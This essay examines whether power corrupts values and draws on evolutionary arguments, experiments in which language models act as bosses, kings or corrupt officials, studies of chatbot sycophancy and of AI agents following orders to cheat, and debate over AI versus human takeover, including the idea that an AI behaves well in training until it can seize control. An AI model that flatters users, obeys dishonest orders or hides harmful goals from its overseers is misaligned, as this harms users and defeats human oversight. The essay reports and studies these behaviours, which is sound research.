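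The evolutionary explanation also predicts that the tendency to be corrupted by power is common. Yudkowsky stresses that people whom power corrupts are not "evil mutants", and that his readers should expect to share the flaw. If the powerful behaved badly because unusually bad people tend to gain power, we would expect the flaw to be rare. The evolutionary explanation also predicts that powerful people will especially want sex, status and advantages for their children, because pursuing these would have left their ancestors with more descendants.

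If this is right, power does change values, because the rebel comes to want, for their own sake, things he didn't want before. But the change could be hard to recognise, because an adaptation that responds to having power might switch off when the power is lost. A fallen ruler who became considerate again would then look like someone who had only been responding to incentives.

### Foraging bands that kept leaders down

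Yudkowsky's story has a chief whom somebody can overthrow and replace, but the hunter-gatherer bands that anthropologists have studied often have no such chief, and they put pressure on anyone who tries to become one. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself and considered it much more important than any doubt about particular tyrants.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers jointly dominate the would-be leader. In a 1993 survey of small societies around the world, he found that people criticised, ridiculed, ignored or moved away from men who gave orders, and in extreme cases killed them. Richard Lee described how the !Kung of the Kalahari belittle a successful hunter's kill so that he won't grow proud. In a band like this, a rebel who turned exploitative after winning would soon face the same treatment. If most of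 our ancestors lived this way, few had the chance to leave more descendants by exploiting power.

Boehm did think, however, that humans had inherited a desire to dominate from their ape ancestors and had learned to suppress it collectively. Bands would hardly need to police would-be bosses so carefully if nobody wanted to be one. An inherited desire to dominate would explain why people enjoy power when they get it, but it doesn't support the distinctive part of Yudkowsky's story, in which a sincere rebel changes once in power.

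Status also seems to have brought some reproductive advantage even in egalitarian societies. Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi (2016) combined results from 33 non-industrial societies and found a modest correlation of 0.19 between men's status and their reproductive success. The correlation was not significantly weaker among foragers than among farmers or herders. But their measures of status included hunting skill and physical strength as well as political influence, so a man could have gained the advantage by being useful, without exploiting anyone.

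### Stalin, Hitler and the pleasures of power

Some absolute rulers fit the predicted pattern closely. Moulay Ismail, sultan of Morocco from 1672 to 1727, reputedly fathered hundreds of children. Stalin and Hitler fit it badly. Stalin dressed plainly and often slept on a couch, although the state maintained several villas for him. His three acknowledged children were all born before he had full control of the Soviet Union. When the Germans captured his eldest son, he reportedly refused to exchange a German officer for him. Hitler had no known children. His public image as a man of simple tastes was partly false. He grew rich on royalties, paid little tax and rebuilt a mountain house at great expense, but luxury doesn't seem to have been his main goal.

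Yudkowsky could reply that evolution gave people a taste for power and not a plan for having children. A ruler could satisfy that taste just by being obeyed and feared, as people who use contraception still enjoy sex. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because almost any tyrant would fit it if wives, villas and fearful colleagues all count as rewards the adaptation makes rulers enjoy.

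Another difficulty with Hitler as an example is that he had set out his hatred of Jews and his wish to conquer land in the east in *Mein Kampf*, years before he became chancellor. Power let him act on an ideal that was murderous from the start. Yudkowsky accepts that Stalin's intentions may not have been good at first either. The explanation works best for idealists who had decent aims and then gave them up. Yudkowsky guesses that most early Communist revolutionaries were like this, but offers no evidence from their private papers.

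### Whether lifted restraint explains as much

A simpler account is that everyone has selfish desires, which fear of other people keeps in check until power removes that fear. This is close to Keltner and colleagues' approach/inhibition theory. It doesn't require a special adaptation for rebels, and it fits well with the bands Boehm described, where fear of the other members restrains people.

The two accounts make different predictions about people who can escape punishment but have no power, such as anonymous thieves. If a lack of restraint explains the whole effect, impunity alone should make people behave about as badly as power does. If people have an adaptation that responds to power, power should change their behaviour even when others can still punish them. An experiment could vary power and impunity separately, but most studies of power mix the two. Ferraz and Finan's finding about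 Brazilian mayors weakly supports the restraint account.

Yudkowsky's own evidence is a moment of introspection. While drafting an account of his experience with a reporter who had written a hostile article about him, he realised that he could tell just his side of the story and nobody would correct him. He felt a rush of pleasure that took several minutes to fade. He interpreted this as his brain's response to unchecked power, but it could equally have been pleasure at the prospect of revenge or of getting away with something.

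### Distrusting one's own case for seizing power

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, also from October 2008, Yudkowsky concluded that if evolution made people feel righteous when they are about to take power for themselves, that feeling is poor evidence that taking it would help anyone else.

Suppose that one time in twenty, a person who could seize power would benefit everyone by doing so. A reliable judge feels sure of this in 90% of those cases and in 5% of the others, so when she feels sure, she is right about half the time. A biased judge also feels sure in 90% of the good cases, but in 60% of the bad ones too. When he feels sure, he is right about 7% of the time, though he may feel as convinced as she does.

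Yudkowsky therefore recommends a flat rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would in fact benefit the tribe. He makes no exception because people could get around a rule about what only *seems* beneficial by answering that their case really is. He thinks people should follow such prohibitions because they have better consequences than letting biased people judge case by case, not because they are right in themselves. He adds that a different kind of mind, one that exaggerated the harm its own gains did to others, would need the reverse rule. Without it, that mind would refuse to breathe for fear of using up somebody else's oxygen.

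The advice to people doesn't really depend on the evolutionary explanation. Anyone who knows how often people have wrongly believed they would be saviours has reason to distrust the same belief in themselves, whatever causes the error.

The conclusion about AI depends much more on the evolutionary explanation. Yudkowsky thought that a Friendly AI, one whose designers had successfully given it good aims, was no more likely to be corrupted by power than to start bleeding. He argued that this weakness comes from humans' evolutionary past and would not appear by itself in a machine with a different history. A commenter asked whether the causes of corruption are peculiar to human evolution or whether competition would also produce them in AI systems. Competition could not select among AIs if only one existed, but Yudkowsky hadn't said that his argument assumed a single AI.

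Even without competition, an AI could behave worse once it had power. If it had always wanted something harmful and had behaved well only because people could shut it down, power would remove that restraint. Power would then reveal the AI's values, as Robert Caro thinks it does in people, rather than corrupt them. Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, could also behave worse for a reason Yudkowsky did not discuss in 2008. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about kings, bosses and dictators, and could copy the behaviour of corrupt rulers without having any of the mechanisms that produced it in them.

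### Experiments that give language models power

Borah (2026) tested something close to this in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each could take up to $30 a round, and whatever remained then doubled, up to the original $120. If less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed. In one version, all four agents were equal and moved at the same time. In another, one agent was a boss who had the same $30 limit but moved last, after seeing what the three workers had taken. In a third, one agent was a king who also moved last but could take everything that was left.

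Across eleven models, the pool's survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, and 72.7% lower with a king. The king's result is weak evidence about values because the king could take far more than anyone else, so the boss is a fairer comparison. For six of the models, the table gives the share of moves in which an agent took more than an equal part of what the pool could replace.

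| Model | Equal agents | Workers under a boss | Boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 7.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 58.9% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.3% | 39.8% | 84.3% |
| o3 | 8.9% | 37.6% | 25.2% |
| o4-mini | 19.8% | 65.6% | 50.3% |

On average, bosses overused the pool in about 60% of their moves, compared with 9% among equals. But the workers' average also rose, to 35%, and two of the six models overused the pool more often as workers than as boss. Having a boss in the group seems to have changed everyone's behaviour, perhaps because workers expected the boss to take whatever they left. Moving last also gave the boss information that equal agents lacked. GPT-5 took more than an equal share in every round as boss, yet the pool survived all twelve rounds in every run and the group earned slightly more in total than equal agents did. Because it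 moved last, GPT-5 may simply have been able to tell how much it could safely take.

In tests of two models, Borah also replaced the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral names but kept the king's powers. This hardly changed how much the models took as king. With the original labels, GPT-4o-mini took about 96% of what the peasants had left, and without them it took 98%. GPT-4o took about 30% either way. These two models were apparently responding to the rules of the game rather than acting out a stereotype. But the experiment has only five runs for each model and version, and its comparison with human kings is hard to trust because GPT-4o-mini supposedly took an average of $72.60 in the first round from pools in which the peasants had left only $15.20.

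*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of five agents contributed to a common fund under a manager who could punish and reward them. When the manager was unpaid, only two of the six models, Claude and Qwen, offered private deals such as favours for votes, but five did when the job paid five tokens a round. This shows that models told to maximise their own earnings will campaign for a paid job, but it doesn't show that holding the job makes them more selfish. Grok contributed to the fund in only 16% of its moves when there was no manager, yet groups with Grok as manager earned nearly as much as groups under Claude, the most successful manager.

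In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) gave models government posts under three sets of institutions and had another model judge the transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed core forms of corruption, such as direct abuse of authority, in 60% of runs under one set and in none under another. The institutions clearly mattered, but comparing them can't isolate the effect of authority itself.

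Studies using dictator games, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum, often find language models generous. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that models tend to split the sum equally, which is more generous than people typically are, though longer background instructions shifted the results considerably. The models have nothing to spend the money on, so they lose nothing by giving it away. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) examines status rather than selfishness, and reports that high-status agents were more persuasive and low-status agents complied more often with harmful requests.

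None of these experiments is a sound test of whether telling a model that it holds power makes it more selfish. A better experiment would keep the model's options, rewards and other information the same, and vary only whether the model was told that others could overrule or replace it.

### Whether human takeover might be worse

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares human and AI rulers, starting with what shaped each of them. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in people whenever these traits helped them survive and reproduce. Parents and societies counter this by punishing bad behaviour, but they can't see people's thoughts or watch them all the time. AI developers choose the training material, can monitor their systems much more closely, and reward them heavily for honesty and kindness. So Davidson expects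 the average AI to meet human moral standards better than the average person does.

He cautions that future systems will probably spend much more of their training on tasks such as programming, with automatic rewards for success. This might teach them to finish tasks efficiently more than to care about anyone. Developers might also mistakenly reward very capable systems for work that only appears good.

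However, we should compare a person who has seized power with an AI that has done so, and both probably have worse values than the average person or AI. The AI that seized power could be worse than the person who did, even if AIs have better values on average. Suppose that people's values, on some scale of goodness, average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AI values average 1, but with a standard deviation of 3, because we know much less about them. If everyone who scores below −1 seizes power, the average human usurper scores about −1.5 and the average AI usurper about −2.8.

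Davidson thinks this picture is misleading, because whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for rules and for other people's authority than on how good their goals are. An AI that takes over has clearly not learned to accept human control, but it may still have learned to care about human welfare. In the example, suppose that the same fractions of people and AI systems seize power, but do so because they score low on respect for rules. If respect for rules correlates only 0.5 with good values in AI, the average AI usurper scores about −0.9 on values, better than the human's −1.5. But if the correlation is also 0.5 in people, the human usurper's score rises to about −0.8, and the AI no longer has an advantage.

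So Davidson's argument depends on willingness to seize power being a worse sign in people than in AI. He has some reason to think it is, because people who would take over the world are more likely to be narcissistic or callous, and some might want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which he considers less likely in an AI. He leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, but describes his essay as a rough note. His argument doesn't require power to change anyone's values. It relies on the values people and AI systems start with and on which people and which AI systems seize control.

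Critics mostly attacked the claim that training gives AI good values. In the forum discussion under *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader objected that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour would earn it reward until it could take over. If systems with good and bad goals behave alike, we can't tell from their behaviour which kind we have. Another reader agreed with Davidson if it turns out to be easy to train AI to have good values, but expected heavier use of automatic rewards to make this hard.

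Another critic pointed out that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended. For example, one network learned to recognise rulers in medical images instead of tumours. Davidson had claimed that an AI would care about things humans can understand, and humans understand rulers, so the example doesn't refute the claim. The critic accepted this but replied that the goals of more complex systems would probably be harder to understand, and admitted having no strong evidence for that.

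The same critic argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to cause human extinction, since almost no competent person wants that. Another reader answered that no one has ever had enough power to test this. The reader argued that Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and that he might have killed nearly everybody if he could have replaced anyone he chose with machines. The critic thought that even a terrible ruler would usually want something from other people, if only their fear, and that things could get better as long as people survived. This seems to be a real advantage of human rulers, but only if they keep preferring human company to that of AI systems made to please them.

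The disagreement about training eventually turned to power. Davidson's defenders asked whether anyone had evidence that Claude would stop being kind if it believed it controlled the world, and his critics replied that good behaviour under human supervision might not carry over to a situation so unlike its training. One participant suggested giving authority to an AI that nobody retrains and that cannot learn from experience, so that holding office could not gradually corrupt its values, as people fear it does with human rulers. However, such an AI would also keep any bad values it had when it took office.

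## Experiments with agreeable AI advisers and obedient AI agents

AI could also affect people in power without holding any authority itself. If a chatbot always agrees with a president, even about whether she was right to sack a minister, she may come to believe that she is rarely wrong. A company director could use software that never refuses an order to do things his staff would refuse to do. Researchers have begun to test both effects, but almost entirely on ordinary people with little at stake.

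### Flattery of chief executives

Sycophancy, an adviser's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is much older than AI. Frightened officials hide bad news from dictators, and managers with less to fear also flatter their bosses. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) studied how flattery and agreement from colleagues affect chief executives. Colleagues admitted to making an average of 3.64 remarks over twelve months that slightly exaggerated the chief executive's insight into strategy, according to Social Science Space. The true figure is probably higher, since few people like to admit to flattery.

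The researchers found no direct link between flattery and a firm's performance, as Roberto (2012) explains on a management blog. Instead, flattery raised executives' opinion of themselves, which made them less likely to change strategy when the firm began to do badly. Flattery here changes conduct by changing beliefs, and an executive who overrates his own judgement may still want the firm to do well as much as before. The influence could also run partly the other way, because vain executives may attract flatterers.

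When chief executives received a lot of flattery and their companies had poor results for a long time, their chance of losing their jobs rose by as much as 64%, according to the Kellogg School of Management (2012). A ruler whom nobody can dismiss could carry on with a failing policy.

Human flatterers also have drawbacks for the person they flatter. INSEAD Knowledge, citing work by Keeves, Westphal and McDonald, reports that managers who flatter their chief executive quickly grow to resent him. Many managers under the American chief executive Al Dunlap may have thought it safest to flatter him, and they were quick to help the investigators who looked into him. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) found that leaders who visibly reward flatterers risk looking naive to onlookers. A chatbot flatters in private and presumably doesn't come to resent anyone, so it could lack both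 of these checks.

### How often AI models take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026; preprint October 2025) compared eleven AI models with people. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on new work, and 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask readers who was in the wrong. Readers had decided against the person asking in all of these posts. The researchers used another model to count the replies that endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do.

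On the requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The researchers label this as the difference from the human rate, so they seem to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. They sided with the user in 51% of the quarrels, compared with 0% for the forum's readers, but only because the researchers chose posts that readers had condemned. The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did across the three sets.

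Those models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which developers have since replaced. A newer study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. That is worrying for people in power, who may be used to getting their way and so push back more.

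Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations of this kind. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test where each had to continue a conversation in which an earlier model had been sycophantic. Anthropic tested its own product with an automated grader and used a stricter definition of sycophancy than Cheng and colleagues did, so the 9% doesn't show that the problem has shrunk since their study. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. Even a clear trend among current models wouldn't show whether a superintelligent adviser would flatter the people it advises.

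### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people and registered their main analyses in advance. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

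People whose chatbot took their side felt more "in the right" by about one point on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger for imagined disputes, where the sense of being right rose by 43% to 62% and willingness to make amends fell by 21% to 28%. In messages to the other person, 50% of those whose chatbot agreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Telling participants that the advice came from a person rather than an AI made no clear difference to these effects.

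The sense of being right is a belief, and it could explain the other effects without any change in values. Someone who wants to treat her sister fairly has no reason to apologise if she thinks she did nothing wrong. To show a change in values, the researchers would have needed to find people who still thought they had wronged someone but cared less about it. The agreeable replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which fits the idea that the replies changed what people noticed and believed. The researchers measured these effects after a single exchange, so nobody knows whether they lasted until the next day.

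Their comparison also had no neutral chatbot. The chatbot that didn't take the user's side disapproved of what the user had done, so the gap could come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them contrite, or both. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than those who had used the neutral one. Much of the earlier effect may therefore come from criticism. This is only partly reassuring for rulers, because an adviser who always agrees also takes the place of one who might have criticised them.

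### Whether agreeable advice changes decisions

To compare AI advice with no advice, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, including investments, forecasts and dictator games. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making their final choice, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to nobody.

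The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from their leanings and reduced the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap to grow. The more sycophantic version had a weaker effect, but even it did not push people further apart than having no advice. The most likely explanation is that biased advice still contains useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people somewhat more accurate.

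The gap can shrink without people becoming less selfish on average. Suppose the generous half would have given away 50 cents of a dollar and the selfish half 10. If the chatbot moves them to 45 and 15, the gap shrinks from 40 to 30, but the average gift stays the same. The experiment also measured choices rather than values, and a selfish person who gives five cents more after a chat may just have noticed a consideration they had missed. Each decision was recorded straight after the conversation, so the results don't show whether the change lasted.

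Other experiments have found that agreement makes people more certain. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 preprint by Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes their effect on people's opinion of themselves. But Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the preprint's experiments, while models made deliberately sycophantic or disagreeable sometimes did.

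Batista and Griffiths, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), used a puzzle to show how agreement can mislead people even when everything they hear is true. In its original form, the task is to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Someone who guesses "rising by two" will feel surer after seeing 8, 10, 12. If the real rule is "any rising numbers", a helper who offers only examples that fit the guess will never reveal the mistake. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the experiment as evidence that using AI can strengthen people's tendency to seek confirmation of what they already think. A ruler could likewise become more certain of a bad policy by reading accurate reports, if his advisers chose only those about its successes.

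### Three weeks of agreement

Most of these experiments end within an hour, but Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They randomly assigned participants to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters, mostly unwise things they had done or were considering.

People who used the agreeable chatbot did not become less intellectually humble than those who used the neutral one, and they were no more likely to think themselves better than the average person. They rated themselves slightly higher against people they knew, but this could be due to chance. They were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with others (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with other people. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem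 to the chatbot as to friends and family.

This is the best evidence so far on whether agreement changes people gradually, and it shows little sign of the inflated self-regard that people worry about in rulers. However, the study didn't measure how much participants cared about others for their own sake, and it lasted only three weeks, far less than a typical reign. The chatbot also ran on a 2024 model that remembered nothing between conversations. Losing interest in old friends would matter more for a ruler, since they may be the only people who tell him he is wrong.

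Rulers would probably also have more choice about their advisers than the participants did. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles, 55% wanted to continue with the agreeable chatbot, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. But people don't seem to want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed the more sycophantic version less than the ordinary one and thought it less useful.

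### Cheating through a machine

An AI adviser leaves the decision and the act to the person who asked, but an AI agent can also carry out the act. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delegating to AI makes people less honest. Each participant saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, whether or not the report was true. The true rolls added up to 35, so a participant who reported ten sixes would gain only 25 cents by lying.

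In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. In the second, 801 people could choose whether to use the program, and about half did. The results were nearly the same in both.

| How participants reported | What they had to do | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Enter each roll | about 95% |
| Program with rules | State what to report for each number | about 75% |
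| Program trained on examples | Choose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | about 50% |
| Program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Participants in the first study were randomly assigned to a method, so the groups should have had similar values. The methods differed in how explicitly people had to order a lie. Köbis and colleagues think that people are uncomfortable seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction reduces this discomfort. If so, the participants wanted the extra money all along, and the dial made them more comfortable taking it. That would be a change in conduct rather than values, which is closer to Caro's idea that power reveals people than to the idea that it corrupts them.

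The 15% probably exaggerates the difference. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest. Someone who chose the setting next to it, perhaps without thinking of it as lying, counted as a partial cheat. But the examples had no such ambiguity, and half the people who used them chose a dishonest set. Each person in the first two studies also made only one set of ten reports, so these studies can't show whether anyone who cheated through a machine later became more willing to cheat without one.

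Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that delegating improved behavior in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also discusses earlier work in which people chose human agents to divide money for them and tended to pick the ones who gave away the least. Köbis and colleagues similarly found that participants who could pick an agent by its record preferred dishonest ones, whether human or machine. Powerful people have always been able to hire someone to do their dirty work, and it remains an open question how much easier AI could make this.

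### Orders that people refuse

In a third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die task in ordinary language, for both a human and an AI agent. Participants asked for dishonesty in about a quarter of their instructions, and no more often from machines than from people. The researchers then paid another 975 people to follow the instructions as the human agents. A fourth study repeated this with a tax on earnings, with the tax going to the Red Cross. This time, participants asked for slightly more dishonesty from machines, intending them to declare 83% of income, compared with 85% for human agents.

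The human and AI agents differed much more in how often they complied. When the instructions called for complete cheating, people complied only about 25% to 40% of the time across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models complied about 95% of the time in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The models behaved much the same when the researchers gave them instructions written for people, so the wording doesn't explain the difference.

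The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have overtaken all four and may refuse more often. The tested models might also be more willing to misreport a die roll than to help with something serious. Adding a warning made them more honest, but a general reminder about fairness had little effect except on GPT-4. A sentence at the end of the user's instructions that expressly forbade misreporting the die worked best. An ordinary customer may be unable to remove a safeguard that the developer has built in, but someone who controls the system could decide whether it has any safeguards.

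Past rulers needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refused. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The party jailed him, and other officers carried out the order. But a government that faces enough refusals has to back down or risk a mutiny.

The figures from the die and tax tasks can illustrate what a ruler would gain from more obedient agents. If 40% of people would obey an order, a ruler who needs 100 willing agents has to ask about 250. The 150 who refuse now know what he wants and may warn his victims or join his rivals. If 95% of AI agents would obey, he needs to ask only about 105. Real soldiers have more to fear than losing a few cents, so they probably obey more often than these participants did, which would make the difference smaller. Still, a ruler with enough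 reliable machines wouldn't need to frighten or pay as many people. In selectorate theory's terms, he could stay in power with a smaller winning coalition.

None of this requires the ruler's values to change, because he may have wanted to give the order all along. But if a general would rather go to prison than obey, the ruler has some reason to reconsider whether the order is right, just as participants who heard criticism from a chatbot were more willing to admit fault. A ruler with agreeable advisers and obedient agents could lose both kinds of warning at once. The experiments tested advice and obedience separately, and only on people who then returned to friends, colleagues and employers who could still say no to them.

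## Whether self-interested preferences survive reflection and copying

A ruler who became an upload could change what he wants by editing his own mind. He could also copy himself, and would then have to decide whether the copies' interests were his own. Several arguments suggest that selfish people in this position would want to alter their preferences. Most of these arguments rely on the idea of reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace its way of making decisions after examining it.

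In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about decision theory, asks why nearly everyone favours themselves over strangers when no baby is born with a description of itself in its brain. Genes can't supply that description, because identical twins start with the same genes, yet each grows up favouring himself over his brother.

Some readers thought this was easy to explain. One pointed out that people feel only their own pleasures and pains. Another suggested that a brain needs only a pointer to its owner, such as "this body", and not a description. An address on a computer's disk works the same way. It leads to the right file on that computer but to some other file on another. Wei Dai accepts that evolution made people selfish, but he wants to know how a selfish mind makes decisions and whether it would want to stay as it is.

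### Three designs for a selfish agent

Wei Dai describes three ways to build an agent that favours itself.

- A perception-based agent wants certain experiences, such as feeling as much pleasure as possible. His example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that picks whatever actions it expects to bring it the most reward.
- A fixed-goal agent wants the world to be a certain way, and its goal contains a detailed description of the agent from the moment of its creation. The goal never changes.
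- A narrowing agent begins by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

The narrowing agent is the least familiar. If *w*ᵢ is the welfare of person *i*, what it wants to maximise after *t* observations is

*U*ₜ = Σ *w*ᵢ, summed over everyone who has made the observations *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ.

The sum at first covers all eight billion people. If each observation rules out half of those who remain, then 33 observations, which a baby could make in a few minutes, leave only the agent.

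People can't start out as fixed-goal agents, because they aren't born with the description of themselves that this would require. Wei Dai therefore thinks that if people are selfish, they either are perception-based or narrowing agents, or used to be and have since turned themselves into fixed-goal agents.

### What happens when an egoist makes a copy

Wei Dai uses a thought experiment to show why some egoists would want to rewrite themselves. Anna, an upload and an egoist, is about to split into two copies. One copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other copy.

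Before the split, Anna doesn't know which copy she will be. If she gives herself an even chance of being either, the two policies are worth

- taking: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- giving: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

She therefore hopes that the copy with the choice will give. But if that copy is a perception-based agent, she will never feel the other copy's pleasure, so she compares 1 for herself with 0 and takes the 1. Her preference is still "that I feel pleasure", but "I" now refers to only one of the two copies.

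The argument doesn't depend on Anna having an even chance of being either copy, which some people doubt because both will exist and each will remember being her. If she cares about both equally, she still has a reason to give, since giving produces 2 units in total and taking produces 1. The chances also don't matter if both copies get the same choice at once. If both give, each ends up with 2. But whatever the other does, each gets 1 more by taking, so two egoists take and end up with 1 each.

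Before the split, a perception-based Anna would therefore benefit from turning herself into someone who cares about both copies' pleasure. In the version with one choice, this change would be worth up to half a unit to her. A narrowing Anna has a similar reason to change herself. Until the split, she cares about both future copies because they share every observation she has made. Afterwards, one wakes up facing a blue wall and the other a green one, and each stops caring about the other. Anna can foresee this narrowing and would want to prevent it.

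Anna doesn't have this problem if her goal is fixed. If the goal covers everyone descended from her, the copy with the choice gives the other 2 units, as Anna wanted. If it covers only the copy that stays on the original computer, the original would keep the 1 unit, while the duplicate would give the original 2. The duplicate would agree with this seemingly unfair arrangement because she has the same goal.

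The conflict resembles a more ordinary one. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, describes how people's preferences can shift merely because a reward is closer, so that someone who set an alarm in the evening presses snooze in the morning. A person who oversleeps often regrets it by noon, but the copy who took the 1 unit has nothing to regret, because she got more of the only thing she wanted. An egoist has a selfish reason to become fairer only before she is copied.

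### Counterfactual mugging

Wei Dai also relies on a thought experiment about money. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov imagines Omega, a being that always tells the truth and can predict what anyone would do. Omega tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 after tails.

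Before the toss, being a person who pays is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and being a person who refuses is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return. A perception-based agent now expects no reward from paying, so it refuses. So does a narrowing agent, because it no longer cares about the version of itself that would have seen heads. Yet both would have wanted, before the toss, to be the kind of agent that pays.

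A reader offered a more everyday version. A woman comes home to learn that her neighbour spent $100 of his own money to buy her one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. The ticket lost, and he would like his money back. Many people would feel that she owes it to him, but she also has to go on living next door to him, and he might have given her a winning ticket whether or not she would have repaid him for a losing one.

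The main theories of rational choice differ on whether to pay Omega. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent should refuse under both causal decision theory, which counts only what an act would bring about, and evidential decision theory, which counts what an act is evidence for. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, the agent should pay, because it should follow whatever policy looked best before it learned how the coin fell.

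Whether paying Omega is the best policy depends on which other beings one might meet. Another reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being that gives $10,000 only to people who would have refused Omega. If the chance of meeting this being instead of Omega is *p*, a payer expects $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a refuser expects $10,000 × *p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%.

Counterfactual mugging has a more basic weakness as an argument against selfishness, because it applies to altruists too. Suppose a woman gives all her money to famine relief. Before the coin toss, she wants to be someone who would pay, since that would buy more food on average. After tails, paying $100 means $100 less food with nothing in return, so if she decides by what she now knows, she refuses. She changes her plan because of the coin's result, and would do so whomever she wanted to feed. In the copying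 case, only the egoist changes her mind. Someone who cares equally about everybody would rather give 2 units than take 1, both before and after the split. Copying therefore gives a better reason to think that self-interest in particular is unstable.

No one has shown in general which ways of making decisions an agent would keep. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time and sketches some basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory, though real people are much less orderly than the agents in such proofs.

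### Freezing, rewinding or staying inconsistent

If some kinds of egoists would want to change, the next question is what they would change into. Wei Dai thinks an AI would use its decision procedure to judge that procedure itself. A narrowing AI would conclude that making its present goals permanent would serve them best, so it would freeze them. People judge themselves by something harder to define, which he calls "normativity" or "philosophy", and this gives them more options.

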